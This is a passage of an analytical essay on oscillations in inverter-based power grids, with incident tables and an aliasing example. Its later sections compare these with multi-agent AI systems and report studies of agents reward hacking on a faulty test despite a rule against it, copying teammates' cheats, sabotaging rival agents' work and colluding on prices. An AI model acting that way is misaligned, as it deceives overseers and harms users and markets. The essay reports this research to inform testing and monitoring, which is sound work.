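| Kauai, 2021 | Two battery plants and a weakened grid | No, at the two sources | Generator failure | Some customers cut off | Within 14 months | Weaker droop, one plant made grid-forming | Strong |
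| Texas, 2023 | Wind farms and series capacitors | Not disclosed | Line fault | Power swings above 1,000 MW | Unpublished | Capacitors bypassed | Strong |
| Scotland, 2023 | One unnamed asset and unknown others | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Generators and links tripped | About a month | New settings at the asset | Strong on the asset, weak on the mechanism |
| Spain, 0.63 Hz, 2025 | Probably one solar plant, amplified by the grid | Reportedly not | Not established | Remedies that raised the voltage | About two months | Lines switched in, exports cut | Fair |
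| Spain and Portugal, voltage cascade, 2025 | Relays and power plants through a shared voltage | Not disclosed | Rising voltage | Blackout | About 11 months | New voltage control rules | Strong |

### Did each controller meet its own requirements?

The clearest case is Texas in 2017, where the wind farms oscillated despite earlier studies and damping controls. On Kauai, two plants fed the oscillation partly because they had been set up to meet the utility's rule for a fast response. Spanish plants that kept a fixed power factor were also following the rules, although other plants disconnected when they should have stayed on.

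There is less evidence that the five West Murray farms were doing what their connection agreements required. According to RenewEconomy's *New modelling exposed grid problems that forced solar farms to cut output*, the Broken Hill farm had been operating since 2015 when AEMO restricted it. Four years of operation suggest, but don't prove, that the farm was complying with its agreement. There are no public test results covering all five farms.

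Hornsea is a counterexample, since its owner accepted that the farm had not met its requirements. *Sub-synchronous oscillations in GB* (ESO, now NESO, 2024) attributes a few of the British oscillations between 2021 and 2023 to interactions between controls, and others to badly tuned controllers or problems with phase-locked loops. It also reports human error, unintended links between control systems, and settings on site that differed from those in the plant's model. A plant with mismatched settings can pass every simulation and still oscillate, because the engineers simulated different settings from those on site.

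Mishra (2025) describes a solar plant on Dominion Energy's network whose reactive power swung in a poorly damped square wave during an outage. Nobody had set performance requirements for the controllers. The plant controller's manufacturer had not supplied a model either, so engineers used a generic one that left out the time delay.

Each controller met its own requirements in some well-known incidents, but not in all. Even where they all did, the requirements may not have covered the conditions in which the plant failed.

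### Do different makers cause the trouble?

The five West Murray farms all had SMA inverters, so oscillations can occur even when the inverters come from one manufacturer. At BorWin1, different companies supplied the link and the turbines, but nobody has published how much each company's software added to the resonance, so it is unclear whether mixing suppliers contributed.

Texas in 2017 involved two turbine makers, but their farms oscillated on different days, so that case is not evidence of a mismatch either.

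Evidence from Dominion also weakly suggests that plants with the same equipment can reinforce one another's oscillations. In *Identifying Oscillations Injected by Inverter-Based Solar Energy Sources*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) found a 22 Hz oscillation that became stronger when one solar plant was exporting power. A weaker oscillation remained when the plant was off, and they suspected that it came from other plants from the same vendor. They had not confirmed this and wanted field tests.

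These two cases don't show that having several makers slows repairs, though it might. At BorWin1, engineers were still looking for the cause more than a year after the problems began. At the SMA farms, a working repair came about a year after the problem was confirmed.

To find out whether mixing equipment from different makers raises the risk, someone would have to compare mixed sites with single-maker sites, including sites that never oscillated. The makers are not public in ten of the table's fifteen rows, so even the incidents cannot be sorted this way.

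### Does a changed grid usually set it off?

Seven of the fifteen episodes began with a fault, a switching operation or the loss of a generator. Similarly, judging by the descriptions in the survey by Cheng and colleagues, a fault, outage or switching operation preceded eleven of its nineteen events, counting the first appearance of the 17 Hz oscillation in West Murray. Two events appeared at high wind output. Three others came as farms began exporting, as new farms joined the network, or with daylight. The survey gives no trigger for the remaining three, and does not list a change of settings as the trigger for any of the nineteen.

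The claim is right more often than not, but a changed grid can matter in two ways. The switched capacitor in Canada in 2015 only disturbed a system that was already poorly damped, while the line outages in Texas changed the damping itself. Engineers can check whether a change affects damping by repeating it. PAC World's *Smart Grid* describes a site where they did this after installing new settings, and the site responded as they wanted. This test is more convincing than a simulation, but an operator would be reluctant to try it where failure could cause a blackout.

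Changes in wind or sunlight can start an oscillation without any change to the network, as at BorWin1 and in the 17 Hz case. ESO found that short-circuit levels and inertia stayed within acceptable limits during the British events of 2023.

Investigators also find it hard to be sure that a controller did not change. The mismatched settings in Britain show that the official record of a controller can be wrong, so an investigator who relies on it could blame the grid for a problem caused by an unrecorded setting. And when a new plant connects, the controller it adds changes the grid for its neighbours.

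### Is retuning one controller enough?

In at least nine of the nineteen surveyed events, engineers changed the controls at the plants. Three of those nine also involved new equipment or changes to the network. Retuning is the most common published remedy, but it often involved more than one plant. SMA changed the controls at five farms, and in Texas two manufacturers had to change their turbines.

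Even in Scotland in 2023, the repair involved more than the main asset. ESO ordered that asset to stop operating until its owner had shown in simulation that the fix worked. Engineers also retuned the voltage controllers of some spinning generators that had responded badly to the oscillation, and changed the protection at plants that had tripped unexpectedly.

None of these repairs put a central computer in charge of the fast controls. In the Australian repair, the published changes, to the phase-locked loop and the reactive current, act inside each inverter. The repair might sound centralized in pv magazine Australia's *Constraints lifted for five West Murray solar farms* (2020), where SMA's Scott Partlin says the new firmware gives a "system conductor" more ability to time the plants, so that they are less likely to get "out of time" with one another.

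The engineers coordinated with each other through AEMO's wide-area model and the joint field tests. After the repair, each inverter could still react on its own, but nobody could have chosen its settings safely without studying the others. The retuning therefore needed a central body, so it is misleading to contrast retuning with central coordination.

Retuning can also make a plant less useful. At the Dominion plant that Mishra describes, engineers greatly reduced the controller's gain. Three months later, the plant was stable during the same outage but slow to respond. The utility was taking unstable plants offline until someone fixed them, but it had set no minimum performance requirement. Owners therefore had a good reason to accept a slow controller.

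Badrzadeh reports that synchronous condensers would also have brought the 7 to 8 Hz oscillation within limits, so successful retuning does not prove that the controller was the only thing wrong.

### How Dominion mistook 22 Hz for 8 Hz

The 22 Hz oscillation on Dominion's network first appeared in the utility's data at the wrong frequency, 8 Hz. In recordings from July 2020, Wang and colleagues saw the voltage swing at 8 Hz from about six in the morning to about eight in the evening. They found the swing in measurements from 25 substations, and a statistical check indicated a single oscillation rather than several.

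The instruments, called phasor measurement units, reported 60 readings a second. Dominion kept only 30 of them to save storage, according to NASPI (2022), a North American group that works on these measurements. At 30 readings a second, reading number k of a 22 Hz swing is

cos(2π × 22k/30) = cos(2πk − 2π × 8k/30) = cos(2π × 8k/30)

The middle step works because 2πk is a whole number of cycles, which doesn't change the value. The readings are identical to those of an 8 Hz swing, so no later analysis of them can tell the two apart. This error, called aliasing, affects any swing faster than half the reading rate, here 15 Hz. The full 60 readings a second showed the swing at 22 Hz, and waveform recordings with 960 samples a second confirmed it.

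On the same recorders, the 17 Hz oscillation in West Murray would have appeared at 13 Hz, and a 19 Hz oscillation on Kauai at 11 Hz. Such an error can mislead investigators. Half a cycle lasts 62 milliseconds at 8 Hz but only 23 at 22 Hz, so engineers who believed the 8 Hz reading might have suspected a slow plant controller when a faster control loop was responsible.

High-speed data were scarce, so Wang and colleagues used the false 8 Hz signal to map where the oscillation was strongest. This was reasonable because they had evidence of only one oscillation at that apparent frequency.

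Most North American utilities reportedly use 30 readings a second for most of these instruments, so some may have recorded fast oscillations at the wrong frequency without noticing. Faster reporting alone does not solve the problem because, as NASPI warns, the instruments' filters can shrink a fast swing and make it look harmless. PAC World describes a case from summer 2022 in which lights flickered for nearly two hours because of an oscillation close to 15 Hz, the limit of what 30 readings a second can capture. The recorders showed the oscillation in distorted form, and the utility heard about it from its customers.

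### Why nobody knows how often this happens

Incidents tend to get published because they were large or because somebody had good instruments. The Spanish blackout was too large to miss. Dominion's oscillation was too small to disturb normal operation, but nearly all of the utility's substations had suitable recorders. Of the nineteen events in the survey by Cheng and colleagues, eight come from four organisations that employed some of its authors: ERCOT, AEMO, Dominion and the Canadian utility Hydro One. Those networks may have had more trouble than others, or their engineers may have been more willing to publish it.

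Better monitoring increases the number of recorded incidents. After the British operator improved its monitoring in 2023, it recorded further oscillations in January and May 2024, which were smaller and better damped than those of summer 2023. A rising count could therefore mean that grids are becoming less stable, that engineers are detecting more of the oscillations that occur, or both.

The count of nineteen is loose because the survey treats the 58 oscillations in north China as one event and the three in Texas in 2017 as another. Counting each oscillation separately would make most of the world's problem appear to be in north China.

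The record of repairs is probably skewed too, because companies have more reason to describe problems they have solved than ones they haven't. Published cases may therefore overstate how often retuning works. Manufacturers' strict nondisclosure terms, which Cheng and colleagues list as an obstacle to modelling, also make it harder for outsiders to check an explanation.

The most important figure missing from the table is the number of plants that never oscillate, which nobody publishes. Five incidents among 50 plants would be alarming, while five among 5,000 might be tolerable, and the table would look the same either way. The table also lacks the number of line outages that pass without trouble. Lines go out of service all the time, so we can infer little about the danger of any one outage from the fact that outages preceded many oscillations.

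No one can use the published incidents to calculate the chance that a new plant will oscillate, or to tell whether that chance is rising. The incidents also don't show that oscillations are rare, even though only a few dozen have been described. An estimate would need a defined group of plants, fast recorders at all of them, and a fixed period in which engineers counted the plants that didn't oscillate as well as those that did.

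## What carries over to AI agents that adapt

The controllers in these incidents reacted to the grid within milliseconds or seconds, but their settings mostly stayed the same until an engineer changed them. This made them easier to study. AEMO could spend up to four days scanning the network around a solar farm because the software on that network would not change during the scan.

An AI agent can change its behaviour without an update from its maker. Some agents keep learning after deployment, so experience changes the numbers inside the model. Most agents built on language models do not, but many store notes from earlier tasks, and all of them respond to their context, the text the model is reading at that moment. When several such agents share a system, each adapts to the others' behaviour while the others are adapting too. This creates a second feedback loop, in addition to the kind that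 made the inverters oscillate.

### Three controllers that retune themselves

A hypothetical calculation shows what the second loop can do. In the earlier example of identical plants, the voltage becomes unstable when the combined gain exceeds about 13.8. Suppose three controllers share that loop, each with a gain of 2, so the total is 6. Each can now adjust its own gain, and its maker has programmed it to raise the total to 10, which corrects errors faster and is still stable. Each controller measures a contribution of 4 from the other two and calculates that its own gain should be 6.

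If the controllers take turns, the first moves to 6, and the other two then measure a total of 10 and leave their settings alone. If all three act at once, the total reaches 18 and the voltage oscillates, because each controller's calculation would have been right only if the other two had kept their settings.

Another round of retuning makes things worse. Each controller measures 12 from the others, which is above the target, so it cuts its gain to zero. In the next round, each one measures zero from the others and raises its gain to 10, for a total of 30. The total then alternates between 0 and 30.

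Smaller steps help. If each of n controllers closes a share s of the gap between the total and the target, then, as long as no gain reaches zero,

new gap = (1 − n × s) × old gap

| Share of the gap each of the three closes | Total gain, round by round |
| --- | --- |
| One third | 6, 10, 10, 10 |
| One half | 6, 12, 9, 10.5 |
| All of it | 6, 18, 0, 30 |

The gap shrinks only if s, the fraction of the gap each controller tries to close at each step, is below 2/n, where n is the number of controllers. If each tries to close half the gap, three controllers settle, four swing indefinitely, and five overshoot by more each time. A developer who tested one controller alone would choose to close the whole gap, because a single controller then reaches its target in one step. The same setting fails with three controllers, because the safe setting depends on how many others are adapting, which the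 developer may not know.

Real controllers could not easily measure the total gain, and a careful engineer would cap each one's gain. Taking turns also requires someone to keep the schedule, and it leaves the first controller with three times the gain of the others.

### What learning theory predicts

Proofs that an adaptive controller will settle usually assume that the system around it is fixed or changes slowly. A second adaptive controller breaks that assumption. The pair may still settle, but the proofs no longer guarantee it.

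Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, prove that learners can overshoot in much the same way as the three controllers. In their simplest model, a large number of drivers choose between two roads, and each road gets slower in proportion to its traffic. After every trip, all the drivers shift towards the road that was faster. If x is the share of drivers on the first road, the next share is

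x / (x + (1 − x) × e^(a(x − b)))

where b is the share at which the two roads are equally slow. The number a is proportional to the number of drivers and also rises with the learning rate, which is how strongly they react to the last trip.

The formula implies that traffic settles if a × b × (1 − b) is below 2. When b is one half, a must be below 8. Suppose 60 percent of drivers start on the first road. If a is 5, the share moves to 48 percent and then 51. With twice as many drivers, a is 10, and the share moves to 36, 70, 24 and 81 percent, and eventually alternates between about 14 and 86 percent.

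Chotibut and colleagues show that every such system has a hidden capacity of this kind, however low the drivers' fixed learning rate is. If the balanced split is uneven, enough traffic produces chaos, in which even a tiny difference at the start eventually leads to a completely different sequence. In the worst case for two equal roads, average travel time approaches twice the best possible. Each road's average share of traffic still matches the balanced split exactly, so those averages would not reveal the problem.

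The number of learners matters in other games too. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) studied games with random payoffs and many possible actions. The range of settings in which learning settled on a single outcome shrank towards nothing as the number of players grew. Chaos was common when players had competing interests and long memories. Players with long memories settled on one of several outcomes when their interests were aligned.

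Even two learners may never settle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) covers games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the best strategy mixes all the options, as in rock-paper-scissors. In these games, players using any of a wide family of learning rules keep returning close to where they started. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) points out that, for one well-known rule, this means no continuous measure of the players' behaviour can rise steadily as they learn. Developers therefore can't use such a score to check whether training is working, as they do when they train a single model.

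*Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) identifies exceptions, which are classes of games where learning can cycle but cannot become chaotic. All of these results concern simple learning rules in stylised games. Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote in their 2025 survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, that they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems of the time. The theory is a good reason to look for instability when many learners update together, but it does not show how often deployed agents will become unstable.

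### Learning controllers on simulated grids

Researchers have started to train grid controllers that adapt. *Policy Gradient-Based EMT-in-the-Loop Learning to Mitigate Sub-Synchronous Control Interactions* (2025) connects a neural network to a detailed waveform simulation of an inverter. Training rewards the network for reducing the energy of oscillations in the inverter's power output. After training, the network adjusts the inverter's gains as grid conditions change.

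*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) trains one agent on a small standard test grid with nine connection points. The agent learned to keep lines from overloading and to increase damping, so oscillations died away faster. The generators could also withstand longer faults.

Both papers use a single learner. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) uses ten, one for each generator. All ten receive the same reward, and each also receives the frequencies of the generators that most strongly affect its own. The method recalculates these neighbours for every fault, because a fault changes which generators are closely linked. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) puts an agent on each power line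 and a manager agent above them.

None of the four designs has separately owned agents learning at the same time from different rewards. A shared reward removes conflicts of interest, and a manager could make agents take turns. Real grids have many owners, and the experiments don't show what would happen if two companies installed self-tuning inverters on neighbouring solar farms.

### Language-model agents in groups

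Hammond and colleagues argue that agents that are safe alone can fail together, for several reasons. Agents that faithfully serve different people can conflict because those people want different things. Errors that would be acceptable in one agent can compound across a network. A group can also gain dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. Experiments published in 2026 support the first two points, although the observed failures mostly do not look like oscillations.

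In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of AI agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. In their 77 scenarios, several users competed for something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. Agents in the computing scenarios could exchange messages, but teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 still achieved only 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. In larger teams, many agents never acted.

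One of their failures does resemble a delayed controller. In scenarios where agents arranged a shared meal or trip, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the final order had been sent the request in at least 94 percent of cases, but had it in context when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes, blocking the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the block.

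Identical agents can also crowd onto the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical instructions had to choose between two services without seeing one another's choices. The paper's figures imply that service A could complete six jobs and service B two. If every agent reads the same evidence that A is working and chooses A, six jobs get done and B sits idle. If each agent instead chose A at random with 81 percent probability, they would complete 7.29 jobs on average. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which agents flooded a shared job queue with requests. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. The concern about identical inverters in West Murray is similar, but the evidence is better here because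 the experimenters knew that the agents were the same.

### Duties that nobody takes on

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave all the agents a common goal, so conflicting interests cannot explain their results. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Even perfect decisions would have cost $1,480 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

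In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two older models and 5 points or less with two others.

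Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software or to fix problems they found outside their own part. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, finding and fixing accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The explanation is plausible but not settled, because a language model labelled these behaviours from the transcripts and the link was weaker in a second task.

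Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent the authority to enforce them. Hornsea similarly lacked a check on the whole system before the 2019 power cut, because nobody had tested the onshore compensators and the turbines together at full capacity.

### Cheating that spreads

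The clearest evidence that context alone can change an agent comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, whose model weights never changed. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. Their instructions prohibited them from writing code just to pass it.

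When agents using the main test model worked alone, 7 percent broke the rule. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' work. In the best-controlled comparison, adding one cheat marked as accepted to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent. The starting rate was high because agents were told in their instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Rejecting cheats offered limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

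In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. After Vaid planted one cheating agent, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When honest agents gave warnings, the warnings kept cheating at 12 percent instead.

The effect has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task.

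This contagion resembles the Spanish voltage cascade more than an oscillation, because each failure makes the next more likely and nothing counteracts the spread. However, Spain's relays responded to rising voltage rather than to what other relays did, while an agent can copy a neighbour that has no physical effect on it.

### Five grid practices applied to agents

Joint testing has the strongest support. Srinivasan and colleagues could not have predicted their teams' results from single-agent tests, and Vaid recommends evaluations in which agents can see one another's graded work. Joint tests are still rare. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. For agents from different organisations, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026),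 a report for the Australian government, recommends a shared test environment that every participant must use.

Good coverage is difficult because an agent test covers one scenario, while a network scan tests small disturbances across a whole range of frequencies. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task but the smallest on a task about recommending news articles, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. Tests also take a lot of computation. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once with teams of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

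An agent's owner could give others a copy of the agent that they can query but not inspect, similar to a black-box model of an inverter. Reid and colleagues say organisations usually have no such access now. They suggest that organisations test their agents against simulated counterparts, such as other copies of the same agent, but warn that the results depend on guesses about how the real counterparts work.

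Even a copy of the model would not be enough. Vaid's agents behaved very differently depending on what was in the shared record, so a useful copy would need the deployed agent's instructions, tools and memory, which may contain customers' private data. Agents also have no known equivalent of the impedance test, so the only way to learn how two of them interact is to run them together.

Retesting after updates also makes sense, because a newer model is not always safer in a team. On the sepsis task, the gap was about 5 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 59 points for the more capable Mythos Preview. Much smaller changes can matter too. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included a sentence about how the system accepts work, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

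But an agent's context changes with every message, and nobody can retest the agent that often. Developers could retest after changes to the model, instructions or tools, and limit what an agent carries from one task to the next. Vaid's results give some support for limiting what carries over. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated on a new problem. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39 percent, close to the 32 percent among agents that had seen no cheat.

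Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to stagger model updates for the most important systems, limit the size and frequency of learning steps, or limit how many agents interact. These measures act on the three things that mattered in the retuning example. Staggering makes the agents take turns, smaller steps reduce s, and fewer agents reduce n.

The principle of fast recording carries over well to AI agents. Paliskara and colleagues could identify the unread messages because they knew when an agent had sent a request and what was in the other agent's context when it acted. A log of final orders would have shown only that the request had failed. In the traffic example, a record of every second trip would show a steady 86 percent on one road, just as Dominion's recorders made a 22 Hz swing look like an 8 Hz one.

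Agents from several organisations would need logs that can be combined. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system and records that participants sign and cannot secretly alter. Companies may object for the same reasons that inverter manufacturers protect their code. Logs of a model's written reasoning also need careful interpretation because, as Vaid notes, that reasoning can leave out what caused the behaviour.

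Safe disconnection is the hardest practice to transfer. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic circuit breakers that first slow agents down and then, if necessary, pause the whole system. Hammond and colleagues also suggest returning agents to an earlier strategy, and note that a trading halt helped contain the 2010 US stock market crash.

The cascade in Spain shows the risk of letting each owner choose a shutdown threshold separately. An agent that stops may also leave work undone. In some of the clinic scenarios in *Worse Together*, the system retired agents that had repeatedly given empty replies. Later calls to those agents went unanswered, and at least 63 urgent patients who called back did not get an appointment in time. Shutting down an agent safely therefore requires handing its unfinished work to a person or another agent, much as a grid operator holds reserve for the loss of a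 power station.

Grid experience also raises doubts about a proposal to delay agents' purchases. Reid and colleagues describe buyers' agents that all switch to the cheapest seller, which then raises its price, so the agents switch again. They recommend a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting purchase. A delay gives people time to intervene, and it helps if the agent checks the price again before buying. But if the agent acts on the old price, the delay could make the swings larger, as late corrections did on the grid.

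### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers have equations for the grid, and an inverter responds to a small ripple with a small, repeatable change. Language-model agents have no comparable equations, and adding one sentence to their instructions can change their behaviour completely. Nobody can calculate a stability margin for a team of agents, or certify an agent by a rule like passivity that would guarantee good behaviour alongside any other agents. Testing agents together can find failures but cannot show that none remain.

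The inverters in West Murray affected one another through voltage, which engineers could measure at any substation. Agents have no single equivalent, because they can interact through messages, prices, files, computing budgets and notes left for later agents. An investigator who monitored only their messages would have missed the cheating in Vaid's experiments, which spread through submitted code.

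Communication can make agents safer than inverters. In the retuning example, three agents that could talk to or anticipate one another could each move to a gain of 3.3 and reach the target together. Anticipation would not be enough for the nine agents choosing between two services, because the best result requires identical agents to make different choices. They would need a message, a random draw or an assigned order.

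Communication does not always help, however. In the clinic scenarios, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 70 percent of the time when they could message one another directly and 81 percent when they could not. The agents that could not send direct messages could still read shared patient notes.

Unlike inverters, agents can also negotiate their way out of a conflict. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, agents began to sabotage the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. In most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or was never settled. Some of the agents in the experiment apologised to another agent and asked for a human to intervene.

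Agents that can agree can also collude, so a stable outcome can be a failure. In another Anthropic experiment, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A steady voltage near its target is a success on a grid, but the steady price in this market was a failure that a test for oscillations alone would have missed.
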